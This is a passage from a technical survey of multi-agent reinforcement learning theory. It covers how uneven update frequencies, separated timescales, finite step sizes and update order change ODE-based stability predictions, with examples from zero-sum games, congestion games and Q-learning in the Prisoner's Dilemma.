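The factor 1/d comes from measuring time by adding up the learning rates of all components. It changes the speed of the motion but not its path, so an analysis that assumes equal frequencies still gives the right stability. The estimates approach an internally chain-transitive set of the ODE with equal frequencies, just as they do when every component changes in every round.

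The effect of uneven updates depends on the learning-rate schedule. With rates of 1/k^β, a component's average speed is proportional to pᵢ^(1−β). A value that the agent updates three times as often as another moves about 1.55 times as fast if β = 0.6, and three times as fast if the rate is constant (β = 0). Rates of 1/k^0.6 satisfy the usual conditions on the sum and the sum of squares, but Yu and colleagues exclude them by also requiring that, for any fixed fraction y, the sum of the first yn rates divided by the sum of the first n approaches 1 as n grows.

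*Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) compares three learning-rate schedules that can meet the requirement for balanced updates. Rates of 1/n meet it if each component's share of the updates converges to a positive number. The larger rates (ln n)/n also work if the shares converge fast enough. The smaller rates 1/(n ln n) need only a positive lower limit on each share, which can keep fluctuating, but they make learning very slow. The first million updates cover about 3.4 units of ODE time, compared with 14.4 for rates of 1/n.

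Requiring the shares to settle is awkward when several agents learn. The shares depend on the policies, and whether the policies settle is usually the question. Near a resting point, one can avoid the circle by treating the shares as extra variables. Let qᵢ be component i's share of updates so far and pᵢ(x) its current frequency. With rates of 1/k, the mean ODE is

dxᵢ/dt = (pᵢ(x)/qᵢ) hᵢ(x)

dqᵢ/dt = pᵢ(x) − qᵢ

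At a resting point, pᵢ = qᵢ and the eigenvalues are those of J together with −1 for each share, so the equal-frequency stability test is correct there. Away from rest, pᵢ and qᵢ differ for an agent that has recently changed its policy, so the agent does not follow the equal-frequency path.

Agents with a constant learning rate can instead divide it by the current probability of the chosen action, a method called frequency-adjusted Q-learning that Kaisers and Tuyls proposed in 2010. This removes the matrix immediately, but an action taken once in 100 rounds then gets steps 100 times as large. If an action's probability is below the learning rate, the step overshoots the target, so the agent has to cap the step size, which brings back some of the unevenness.

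### Keeping uneven estimates bounded

Convergence proofs also need the estimates to stay bounded. Borkar and Meyn presented their 2000 paper as the first to prove convergence for a class of asynchronous algorithms without assuming boundedness. According to Yu and colleagues, however, they asserted boundedness in the asynchronous case without an explicit proof. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar relied on that assertion in the original analysis of RVI Q-learning, a method that maximises average reward per unit of time, and later analyses gave incorrect arguments for boundedness. Yu and colleagues prove boundedness under more general noise conditions, but only for algorithms without communication delays.

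The gap mattered for average-reward learning because it has no discount factor and its updates are generally not contractions. Yu and colleagues therefore consider balanced updating crucial there, whereas discounted Q-learning allows much more freedom in which values the agent updates and when.

Delays create another kind of unevenness, because components respond to old values of one another. *Distributed Stochastic Approximation Algorithms and Heavy-Tailed Age of Information* (2026) treats delays that are occasionally very long. With shrinking learning rates, the sum of the rates over the delay tends to zero, so the estimates change less and less while a message is on its way. At rates of 1/n, a delay of 1,000 updates spans about 0.1 units of ODE time after 10,000 updates and 0.001 after a million. The proof that the estimates stay bounded can therefore use an ODE without delays, but it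 requires the simplified ODE for very large estimates to pull directly inward, with ⟨h∞(x), x⟩ ≤ −c‖x‖² for some positive c. The linear example with the threshold of 3 fails this condition even at equal frequencies. With a constant learning rate, a given delay doesn't shrink in ODE time as training continues.

### Frequencies that depend on the policy

A Q-learner with a constant learning rate has a frequency matrix P(x) that changes with its estimates, but testing local stability at a resting point requires only the frequencies at that point. The derivative of pᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) has two terms, one with the derivative of hᵢ and one with the derivative of pᵢ. The second term vanishes at the resting point because it is multiplied by hᵢ, which is zero there.

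Further away, the way the frequencies vary helps determine which starting points lead to rest and whether there is a cycle around it. Perkins and Leslie handle this variation without calculating it. They allow the choice of components to depend on the current estimates and on which components the learner updated last. The choices must form a Markov chain that can reach every permitted combination of components, and its probabilities must be Lipschitz in the estimates. Under these conditions, the long-run frequencies stay above some positive number ε. Perkins and Leslie then replace the unknown matrix with the set of all diagonal matrices whose entries lie between ε and 1, which gives a differential inclusion:

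dx/dt ∈ { P h(x) : every pᵢ between ε and 1 }

If some set attracts all solutions of this differential inclusion, the learners converge to it. The theorem requires that the estimates stay bounded and that each component's learning rate shrink with its own number of updates. The rates do not have to balance the components, so the theorem also covers schedules such as 1/k^0.6.

This generality makes the test very conservative. The inclusion contains every mixture of frequencies, and the mixture can change at any moment. In the example with the threshold of 3, any ε below 1/3 allows a constant ratio above 3, so the inclusion has solutions that spiral outward and the theorem can't establish stability, even if the real agents always update equally often. If the permitted ratios stay just below 3, every constant ratio is stable, but frequencies that vary in step with the oscillation can still make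 it grow.

For the Boltzmann rule, ε can also be extremely small. If two actions have values between 0 and 25 and the temperature is 1, the probability of one action can be as low as about 10⁻¹¹. This is positive, as the theorem requires, but in practice the agent would never take that action. Epsilon-greedy agents avoid this problem, but their policies jump, which violates the Lipschitz condition. The theorem is most useful for systems that are stable at any update frequencies, such as contractions and teams.

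### Fast and slow learners

Large differences in update speed can make the analysis easier. If one learner updates much faster than the other, it has time to settle while the slow learner barely moves, so the slow learner always responds to an opponent that appears to have settled.

Borkar turned this idea into a theorem in 1997. Let the fast estimates x have the mean ODE dx/dt = h(x, y) and the slow ones dy/dt = g(x, y). The main conditions are:

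- Both learning rates shrink in the usual way, and the slow rate divided by the fast one goes to zero. Rates of n^(−0.6) and 1/n qualify.
- For every fixed y, the fast ODE has one resting point x̂(y) that attracts all its solutions, and x̂ is Lipschitz in y.
- The slow ODE with the settled value inserted, dy/dt = g(x̂(y), y), has one resting point that attracts all its solutions.
- The estimates stay bounded.

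Both sets of estimates then converge to the corresponding resting point. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) follows the same steps for a wider class of slow updates. The proof first treats y as constant and shows that the distance between x and x̂(y) goes to zero. It then replaces x with x̂(y) in the slow ODE and shows that y converges to a set of solutions. Strong monotonicity ensures that the fast process has only one resting point.

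In the example with the threshold of 3, the analysis depends on which learner is fast. If learner 2 is fast, it settles at y = 2x/3 and learner 1 follows dx/dt = x − 8x/3 = −5x/3, which is stable. If learner 1 is fast, it follows dx/dt = x − 4y with y fixed, and x diverges, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Real training usually fixes the timescale ratio, the slower speed divided by the faster one, at a positive value. Fiez and Ratliff studied this case in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games in which one learner descends a function and a faster learner ascends it, a common setting in two-timescale training of neural networks. They proved that a resting point is stable for every sufficiently small positive timescale ratio exactly when it is a strict local minmax point. At such a point, the ascending learner is at a strict local maximum, and the descending learner is at a strict local minimum once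 it accounts for the other's best response.

The function −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4 shows how the threshold arises. The descending learner follows dx/dt = x − 2y. If the ascending learner is τ times as fast, it follows dy/dt = τ(2x − y/2). The trace is 1 − τ/2 and the determinant is 3.5τ, so the origin is stable only when τ exceeds 2, which means a timescale ratio below one half. With y fixed at zero, the origin is a maximum of the function the descending learner is minimising. But the ascending learner's best response to x is y = 4x, and substituting this gives 3.5x², which has a minimum at zero. The threshold depends on the function and can be far below one half, so a result that assumes an unlimited separation of speeds gives little information about any particular ratio.

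Unequal speeds can also stabilize a system of several learners that is unstable at equal speeds. Suppose three learners form a ring in which each follows dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ − 3xⱼ, where j is the learner before it. At equal speeds, two of the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 2.6i, and the oscillation grows. At relative speeds of 1, 1/10 and 1/100, they become about −0.04 ± 0.16i, so the system settles slowly. The oscillation grows only if each learner passes a disturbance on before it fades, and the slow learners mostly average the disturbance out.

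In 2003, Leslie and Collins proved a result of this kind for games, extending the theory to more than two timescales and giving each player its own. Their algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with shared rewards. It also converges in a many-player version of Matching Pennies and in Shapley's variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, two well-known games where most learning algorithms fail if the players learn equally fast. Uneven updating is therefore not a defect in itself, but an ODE that leaves it out can wrongly predict convergence, or predict cycles that the real learners avoid.

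Separate timescales and uneven updates often occur together, and theorists have combined results on the two. Perkins and Leslie use differential inclusions to do this and apply the result to a single agent that learns in an environment with states. *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) proves convergence for an asynchronous method in which one set of variables ascends and another descends. The proof relates ODEs with time-varying frequencies to ODEs with equal frequencies.

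### When agents change their policies at different times

In the unsynchronised algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues, agents create the separation of speeds by waiting to change their policies. Each agent follows one policy for a long exploration phase, apart from occasional random actions, and updates its Q-values every round. At the end of the phase, it keeps the policy if it is close to the best one according to those values. Otherwise, it either keeps the policy anyway, with a probability called inertia, or switches to one that looks nearly best.

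Agents can end their phases at different times. Each agent chooses its own phase lengths, as long as every phase lasts between T and RT rounds for some fixed ratio R. This limit prevents fast agents from changing policy many times during one slow agent's phase.

Their theorem covers weakly acyclic games, in which some series of best responses by one agent at a time leads from any combination of deterministic policies to an equilibrium. Team games are an example. If the learning rates are small enough, and T is long enough for those rates and for R, then at any sufficiently late moment the agents' policies form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired.

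The agents need constant learning rates because an opponent may change its policy in the middle of a phase. Suppose this happens after an agent has updated a value 5,000 times. With rates of 1/k, the value is a plain average, and after another 5,000 updates half of its weight is still on data from the opponent's old policy. With a constant rate of 0.08, the weight on old data falls below 0.1% after 83 updates. However, a constant rate leaves permanent noise in the values, which the agents tolerate by keeping any policy that looks close enough to the best.

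Inertia solves a separate problem, which arises when both players switch actions at once. In the two-player game that Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated, the players should choose matching actions in one state and different actions in the other. If they are wrong in some state and both switch, they are still wrong, and this can repeat indefinitely. With inertia, one player sometimes keeps its action while the other switches, which corrects the mistake.

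In 500 trials with phases of 5,000 to 15,000 rounds and an inertia of 0.2, the share at equilibrium rose from 26.4% at the start to 72.8% after 20,000 rounds and 98.4% after 40,000. The proof relies on a far more pessimistic lower bound for the chance of reaching equilibrium within a few rounds of policy changes, about 7 × 10⁻¹² for this game and these settings. The theorem thus establishes that suitable settings exist, but in practice one would have to find them by experiment.

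In *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, Maheshwari and colleagues (2022) study agents that update their value estimates quickly and asynchronously while continually adjusting their policies on a slower timescale. In a Markov potential game, a single function, called the potential function, rises whenever one agent's policy change increases its own long-run reward. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the policies converge with probability one to the set of Nash equilibria. The potential function, like a team's shared reward, rules out cycles in which everyone keeps improving. Convergence does not always require such a function. In *Decentralized Q-learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that a two-timescale method converges in two-player zero-sum games, which generally have no potential function.

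### Exploration in actor-critic learning

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate timescales to study games that do cycle. Each agent's critic, which estimates values, learns much faster than its actor. The critic updates only the value of the action taken in the current state, so its ODE contains a frequency matrix, which holds the probability of visiting each state-action pair. But with the policies nearly fixed, the critic's update is a contraction, and it converges to the correct values whatever those frequencies are. The actor uses these values to adjust the policy in every state after every round, so its slower ODE has no frequency matrix.

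That ODE is simplest for z, the logarithm of an action's probability divided by that of a reference action:

dz/dt = D(z) − ηz

Here D(z) is the difference between the two actions' values under the current policies, and η is the strength of exploration. The agents explore because their objective includes a bonus for more random policies. The term −ηz makes old preferences fade unless current values still support them.

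Geng and colleagues prove that, without exploration, the dynamics preserve a weighted volume. A region of starting policies can change shape but cannot shrink to a point, so no equilibrium in which every action has positive probability can attract all nearby policies. With exploration, such an equilibrium is stable exactly when η is larger than the largest real part of any eigenvalue of D's Jacobian.

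They tested the ODE on a version of Matching Pennies with two states, in which the agent that wins by matching in one state loses by matching in the other. The critic's learning rate was 0.01 and the actor's was 0.0000001, so the critic's was 100,000 times larger. Without exploration, the policies followed closed cycles when the discount factor was 0. At a discount factor of 0.5, the paths were more complicated, but the simulation stayed close to the ODE. At 0.95, the simulation matched the ODE at first and then diverged from it. The ODE is chaotic at this discount factor, so changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to a very different path. The ODE therefore correctly predicted that learning would not settle, but it could not predict the agents' policies for long. With exploration (η = 0.1), the chaos disappeared at every discount factor they examined. At 0.95, solutions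 from ten random starting points all converged to choosing each action with equal probability.

Exploration also changed which outcomes were stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma where any defection leads to a degraded state with no rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, weak exploration (η = 0.5) left both a cooperative and a defective equilibrium, and only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, the defective equilibrium disappeared and all starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 3 and 5.5, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperation.

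These results depend on a very slow actor. At the rate used in the Matching Pennies simulation, one unit of time in the slow ODE takes ten million rounds, so with η = 0.1 a preference takes ten units, or 100 million rounds, to fade to 37% of its size. The stability condition also assumes that all actors learn equally fast. If they do not, a matrix of relative speeds multiplies the right-hand side of the slow ODE and can again change its stability. For two agents with two actions each that ignore future rewards, the two-parameter result rules out such a change, because an agent's own policy does not affect the values of its actions and both diagonal entries are −η. This argument no longer applies when agents take future rewards into account, because their policies then affect those values.

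## What a finite step size and the order of updates change

A mean ODE moves the estimates continuously, whereas a learner moves them in jumps. To study the jumps without the noise, suppose that every update equals its average:

x ← x + α h(x)

This rule is a deterministic map from the current state to the next. It has the same resting points as the mean ODE at every learning rate α, but a point's stability can differ between the two.

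### The largest safe step

Near a resting point, each eigenvalue λ of the ODE describes a pattern of motion that one step of the map multiplies by 1 + αλ. The pattern shrinks if this number has a modulus below 1. With Re λ for the real part of λ,

|1 + αλ|² = 1 + 2α Re λ + α²|λ|²

which is below 1 when

α < −2 Re λ / |λ|²

An estimate that moves towards a fixed target has λ = −1, so the limit on its rate is 2. At a rate of 1 it reaches the target in one step, and above 2 it overshoots by more than its original distance. Rotation lowers the limit, which is 0.4 for λ = −1 ± 2i.

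A strictly stable point, where all eigenvalues have negative real parts, stays stable at any learning rate below the smallest of their limits. If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, the modulus exceeds 1 at every learning rate, so smaller steps cannot make the point stable. Lowering the learning rate is therefore a practical way to test what causes a cycle, such as one between cooperation and defection. A cycle that disappears at lower rates comes from the finite step size, while one that persists however low the rate comes from the ODE.

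Uneven update rates can lower the largest safe learning rate. In the earlier two-learner example with a threshold of 3, if learner 1 moves f times as fast as learner 2, the largest safe learning rate is (3 − f)/(5f). This is 0.4 for f = 1, 0.1 for f = 2 and 0.007 for f = 2.9. A learning rate of 0.2 is therefore safe at f = 1 but unsafe at f = 2, although an ODE with the correct update frequencies predicts stability in both cases.

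The limit matters when agents react to one another. A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment does not have this problem, because its average update is a contraction at any learning rate up to 1.

The eigenvalue rule covers only small disturbances. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) proves a version for two-player zero-sum games that holds from any starting point. If each player's own curvature is at least m and the gradients have Lipschitz constant K, a learning rate of at most m/(4K²) guarantees convergence. The eigenvalue rule's limit is at least 2m/K², so it is at least eight times as high.

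When λ is purely imaginary, the limit is zero. Solutions of the linear ODE circle forever, while the map's iterates spiral outward at any learning rate. This map describes learners that all update simultaneously, and a different update order can give a different result.

### One ODE, two outcomes

Let one player choose x to minimise xy and the other choose y to maximise it. If each follows its own gradient, the ODE is

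dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

Its eigenvalues are ±i. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players move in a circle.

Suppose they update simultaneously, with x ← x − αy and y ← y + αx, both computed from the old values. The new squared distance is

(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by the square root of 1 + α². At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as large. The distance grows because each step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it.

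Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduces the growth over the same span of ODE time to 5%, as expected from Kurtz's theorem. But at any constant rate, the distance still grows without limit because the circles are not attractors. With shrinking rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance grows by a total factor of about 1.92, but the players still circle forever.

When the players take turns, so that the second player responds to the new value of x, the quantity x² + y² − αxy stays constant. After x moves, x² + y² + αxy has the value that x² + y² − αxy had before, and y's move reverses the sign of the αxy term again. For α below 2, the states with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse, so the players stay bounded without converging.

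At α = 0.1, the ellipse is about 5% longer than it is wide. At α = 1, players who start at (1, 0) return there after six rounds, whereas players who update simultaneously would be eight times as far from the origin as when they started. At α = 2, the ellipse opens into two parallel lines and the players move away without bound, from (1, 0) to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and so on. Both procedures have the same mean ODE, so analyzing that ODE cannot distinguish them.

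The protection comes from strict alternation, not just from having separate clocks. If two independent clocks with the same average frequency decide who updates next, each player is equally likely to move, and the expected squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + α²/2 per update. With α = 0.1, after 200 updates (about 100 per player), the root-mean-square distance is 1.65 times its initial value, almost the same as after 100 simultaneous steps.

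The order of updates can determine whether players converge, even at a strictly stable point. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds weak damping to a game of this kind, but its printed equations have the wrong sign on one damping term. With the sign corrected, the eigenvalues are −0.09 ± i, and simultaneous updates converge only at learning rates below 0.179. At the paper's rate of 0.2, simultaneous players spiral outward, while alternating players converge.

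### Zero-sum games in general

In most games, players choose probabilities, which cannot grow without limit but can still move away from equilibrium. The multiplicative weights rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(α × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In Matching Pennies, with rewards of 1 and −1, let x and y be the players' log-odds, the logarithm of one action's probability divided by the other's. Near equilibrium, simultaneous updates change x and y just as they do in the xy game, so the players spiral away from even odds towards nearly deterministic choices.

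Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that players who update simultaneously move away from equilibrium and towards the boundary in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, one that gives each action a positive probability. This holds even if the players use different or decreasing learning rates. The corresponding ODE, the replicator equation, keeps them at a constant distance from equilibrium, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When such learners are said to "converge to equilibrium", this refers to their average play over the run. Their strategies at a given time may be far from equilibrium.

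Alternating updates preserve more of the ODE's behaviour than simultaneous ones do. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) extends the xy calculation to unconstrained zero-sum games with any payoff matrix A. The strategies stay bounded if the product of the two learning rates is below 4/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, so one player can learn very fast if the other is slow enough. The paper's theorem also includes equality, but the example at α = 2 shows that the strategies can then be unbounded. Alternating updates also preserve volume in the space of strategies, whereas simultaneous ones expand it. When the strategies are also bounded, players starting from almost any point return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often.

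Bailey and colleagues also bound an alternating player's regret, which is the reward it would have gained by always playing some fixed strategy minus the reward it earned. The player's reward between updates equals the change in its squared strategy divided by its learning rate. Summing these changes cancels all but the first and last terms, so regret stays below a constant however long play continues and whatever the opponent does. This way of counting rewards somewhat favours the learner, because half of the rewards come from playing an updated strategy against the opponent's old one.

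When each player has curvature of its own, alternating updates speed up convergence. Simultaneous players need a learning rate of about m/K², which removes a fraction of about m²/K² of the error per step, so the number of steps grows like κ², where κ = K/m. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* that alternating players converge much faster near equilibrium. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives the growth rates as κ for alternating players and κ² for simultaneous ones, apart from logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, that is roughly 100 steps instead of 10,000. People who train pairs of neural networks against each other often alternate already.

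*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to games in which players choose probabilities over their actions. It proves that, with an interior equilibrium and a small constant learning rate, the average strategies of alternating players approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T after T rounds. Its numerical worst-case analysis suggests a rate of only 1/√T for simultaneous players. At these rates, getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes ten times as many rounds with alternating updates and a hundred times as many with simultaneous updates.

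The xy game shows where the 1/T rate comes from. Each update of y adds α times the current x, so the sum of all the x values is the total change in y divided by α. Alternating the updates keeps y bounded, so this sum is bounded too. Dividing it by T gives an average x that shrinks like 1/T, although x and y themselves keep circling.

*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026) obtains the rate (log d)/T for alternating players with up to d actions each. In general-sum games, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of actions under which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

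Alternation is not always necessary or sufficient for fast convergence. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) presents a method in which each player predicts that its next rewards will resemble its last ones. With this method, both players' regret stays below a constant whether they update alternately or simultaneously. Nan and colleagues cite a proof that alternating players can still be limited to a rate of 1/√T in fictitious play, where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play.

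### Cycles and chaos from large steps

In zero-sum games the ODE was already on the borderline. Large steps can also create cycles where the ODE plainly converges. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two agents who each choose one of two roads. A road costs each user half the number of agents on it. Both agents start with the same probability x of choosing road 1 and update simultaneously from expected costs, so they always share the same x. The replicator equation becomes

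dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(x − 1/2)

Its eigenvalue at x = 1/2 is −1/4, which makes the largest safe step 8.

Palaiopanos and colleagues use a step size of 10. From almost every shared starting point, the agents approach a cycle of two states, with x at about 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. Each agent avoids the road that was crowded in the last round, so both crowd the other road. An ODE in one variable cannot produce such a cycle, because x would have to pass through the resting point to get from one side to the other.

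The cycle requires identical agents. Near the cycle, a small difference between their log-odds more than doubles every round. Agents who learned from the costs they happened to experience would soon differ and could settle on separate roads, which is an equilibrium. The order of updates also matters, because agents in congestion games always converge if they switch to a better option one at a time.

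In a second example, each user adds 1.4 times as much delay to one road as to the other, and the step is 40, more than twice the safe limit of 17.8. Palaiopanos and colleagues find a cycle of length three. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length, and an uncountable set of starting points whose trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos.

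Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, apply the same map to a large population that divides its traffic between two roads, which removes the need for two identical agents. Let b be the share of traffic on road 1 at equilibrium, and let s be the learning rate times the total traffic, with costs scaled so that the two roads' costs per unit of traffic add up to 1. The equilibrium is stable if

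s < 2 / (b(1 − b))

With b = 1/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the equilibrium becomes unstable when traffic exceeds 80 units, even if no agent changes how it learns.

Whether a step is large thus depends on the size of the rewards. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) shows this in a chaotic game with one road whose cost rises with traffic and one whose cost is fixed, where step size and cost affect the motion only through their product. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) gives an explicit step size above which two players can oscillate, though its example again needs specially chosen starting values.

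Bielawski and colleagues show that even when the dynamics are chaotic, the long-run average share of traffic on each road equals its equilibrium share, from any starting point between 0 and 1. The same is not true of total travel cost, because it grows with the square of the load. For b = 1/2 and s = 10, the population alternates between the splits 0.145 and 0.855, and its average cost is about 50% higher than at equilibrium.

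A typical run can look regular even when the system has Li–Yorke chaos. If b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and s is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of n steps. At s = 26 and b = 0.3868, a cycle of four steps and one of six are both stable, and the starting point determines which one the population approaches.

A small change to the rule can also remove the cycles. The exponential rule multiplies an action's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the action's cost. The linear rule multiplies it by 1 − ε × cost. Both approach the replicator equation for small ε, but Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear rule converges in all congestion games with isolated resting points, provided every multiplier stays positive. In their first example, the same nominal learning rate ε gives the exponential rule a step of 10 but the linear rule an effective step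 of only about 4 near equilibrium, half the safe limit.

### Putting the lost terms back into the ODE

An ODE can include the effect of finite steps if it contains the learning rate. Lu (2020), in *An O(s^r)-Resolution ODE Framework for Understanding Discrete-Time Algorithms*, derives such equations by matching the ODE's movement over a time α to one actual update. The solution of dz/dt = h(z) moves by αh + (α²/2)Jh plus smaller terms, where J is the Jacobian of h. A simultaneous update moves by αh alone. Removing the surplus gives

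dz/dt = h − (α/2) J h

The error per step is then of order α³, compared with α² for the plain ODE.

In the xy game, Jh points toward the equilibrium, so subtracting it adds an outward push. The distance from the equilibrium grows like exp(αt/2). With α = 0.1, this predicts growth by a factor of 1.649 over 100 steps, close to the exact factor of 1.645. Lu uses the same expansion to explain why the extragradient method converges in this game. That method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original point. It has the same plain ODE, but its correction has the opposite sign and pushes inward. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) similarly derives separate equations for several other methods that share the same plain ODE.

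Rosca and colleagues derived the corrections for alternating updates. In the xy game, their ODE becomes

dx/dt = −y + (α/2)x

dy/dt = x − (α/2)y

This equation conserves x² + y² − αxy, as the alternating players do, and gives the correct limit of α = 2. Its timing is less accurate. At α = 1, its solution takes the equivalent of 7.3 rounds to go once around the ellipse, while the players take six.

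For simultaneous updates, the correction replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ − αλ²/2. How well this predicts the largest safe learning rate depends on the eigenvalue:

| Eigenvalues of the plain ODE | Largest safe rate, exact | Largest safe rate, corrected ODE |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 ± i | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| −1 ± 2i | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| −1 | 2 | no limit |

The correction works well when only small steps are safe. With eigenvalues of −1 ± 2i and a learning rate of 0.5, the corrected ODE predicts convergence, but the learners diverge. With an eigenvalue of −1, it fails to predict any overshooting.

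Adding more terms to the correction does not always make the ODE more accurate. An ODE that matched the map exactly would have the eigenvalue ln(1 + αλ)/α. The correction keeps the first two terms of its power series, which diverges when |αλ| exceeds 1. An estimate with λ = −1 and a learning rate above 1 overshoots its target at every step, and no ODE for that estimate alone can reproduce this. Rosca and colleagues themselves call methods that study the discrete updates directly "indispensable".

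Other continuous models represent the oscillation differently. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "principal flow" that depends on the loss function's curvature in each direction and captures both oscillation and divergence. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models neural networks when the largest curvature of the loss stays near 2/α, where the plain ODE no longer applies. Its three coupled ODEs track the centre, direction and size of the oscillation, so the centre can move smoothly while the network's parameters jump from side to side.

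## The Prisoner's Dilemma calculated exactly

An ODE can mispredict stability because it leaves out update frequencies or because it ignores the finite steps that real learners take. Two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma have only four estimates between them, few enough to calculate the effect of each omission separately. Since 2003, researchers have often described such learners with an equation that leaves out the update frequencies.

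### A replicator equation for Q-learning

The replicator equation comes from evolutionary biology, where a strategy spreads through a population if it earns more than the average. In 1997, Börgers and Sarin connected it to a simple learning rule called Cross learning. A Cross learner chooses an action, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and moves its policy a fraction r of the way towards always choosing that action, without keeping any value estimates. Each round updates the probability of every action, so no action is updated more often than another.

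Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, extended the connection to Q-learners that use the Boltzmann rule. The derivation starts from that rule. If π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), then

d ln π(a)/dt = (1/T) [ dQ(a)/dt − Σ π(b) · dQ(b)/dt ]

An action therefore becomes more likely when its value rises faster than the average value does. The next step treats every value as if the agent updated it all the time:

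dQ(a)/dt = α [ r(a) + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

Here r(a) is the average reward for action a against the opponent's current policy. The term γ · max Q is the same for every action, so it cancels when one subtracts the average. The Boltzmann rule also gives Q(a) = T ln π(a) plus a constant, and the constant cancels too. What remains is

dπ(a)/dt = (α/T) π(a) [ r(a) − Σ π(b) r(b) ] − α π(a) [ ln π(a) − Σ π(b) ln π(b) ]

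*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) calls the first part exploitation and the second exploration. Exploitation is the replicator equation, and exploration pushes the policy towards even odds.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns 1 + q more than cooperation if the opponent cooperates with probability q. An agent that cooperates with probability p then follows

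dp/dt = −α p(1 − p) [ (1 + q)/T + ln(p/(1 − p)) ]

At a temperature of 1, the only resting point is p = q = 0.2267, which economists call a logit quantal response equilibrium. Each agent chooses the better action more often, but not always, and responds to the other agent's actual play.

The equation is convenient because it has one variable per agent, contains no discount factor and does not depend on how high the values are. These properties all follow from the assumption that both values change at once. The factor π(a) in the equation comes from the Boltzmann rule, although it looks like an update frequency. A Q-learner's update frequency would add a second π(a), inside dQ(a)/dt. The term γ · max Q would then have a different weight for each action and would no longer cancel.

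Bloembergen and colleagues state this assumption and note that it makes the predictions differ from how Q-learning behaves. Others do not state it. For example, *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) asserts that the equation "accurately captures the behaviour of learning agents". *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) also uses the equation, but gives an update rule in which every action receives a reward at every step. The equation is a reasonable approximation for that learner, which corresponds to the pricing algorithms that Asker and colleagues call synchronous. Results of this kind can be correct theorems about the equation but of little use for predicting the behaviour of an agent that sees only the reward for its own choice.

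### Changing the learner to fit the equation

In 2010, Kaisers and Tuyls traced the discrepancy to update frequencies. They kept the equation and changed the algorithm to frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which they argued also learned more smoothly. Leslie and Collins had used a similar correction in 2005.

The practical version, which caps the step size, uses a rate of α · min(β/π(a), 1), where β is a small number. On average, each value then moves by α · min(β, π(a)) times the gap to its target each round. If β is 0.1 and an agent cooperates 23% of the time, both its values move at the same relative speed, though more slowly than before. If it cooperates once in 1,000 rounds, its value for cooperation moves at a hundredth of the relative speed of its value for defection. The correction therefore fails when an agent has almost stopped choosing an action. For games with two players and two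 actions each, Bloembergen and colleagues cite two independent proofs, both based on the replicator model, that frequency-adjusted learners converge near a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls.

*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) uses another method, which also works in games with several states. The agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of K rounds, then average what they experienced with each action and update the value of every action they took. As K goes to infinity, every action occurs and the noise in the averages vanishes. Time remains discrete, so the model is a map. In a game with one state, its continuous-time limit is the replicator equation with exploration.

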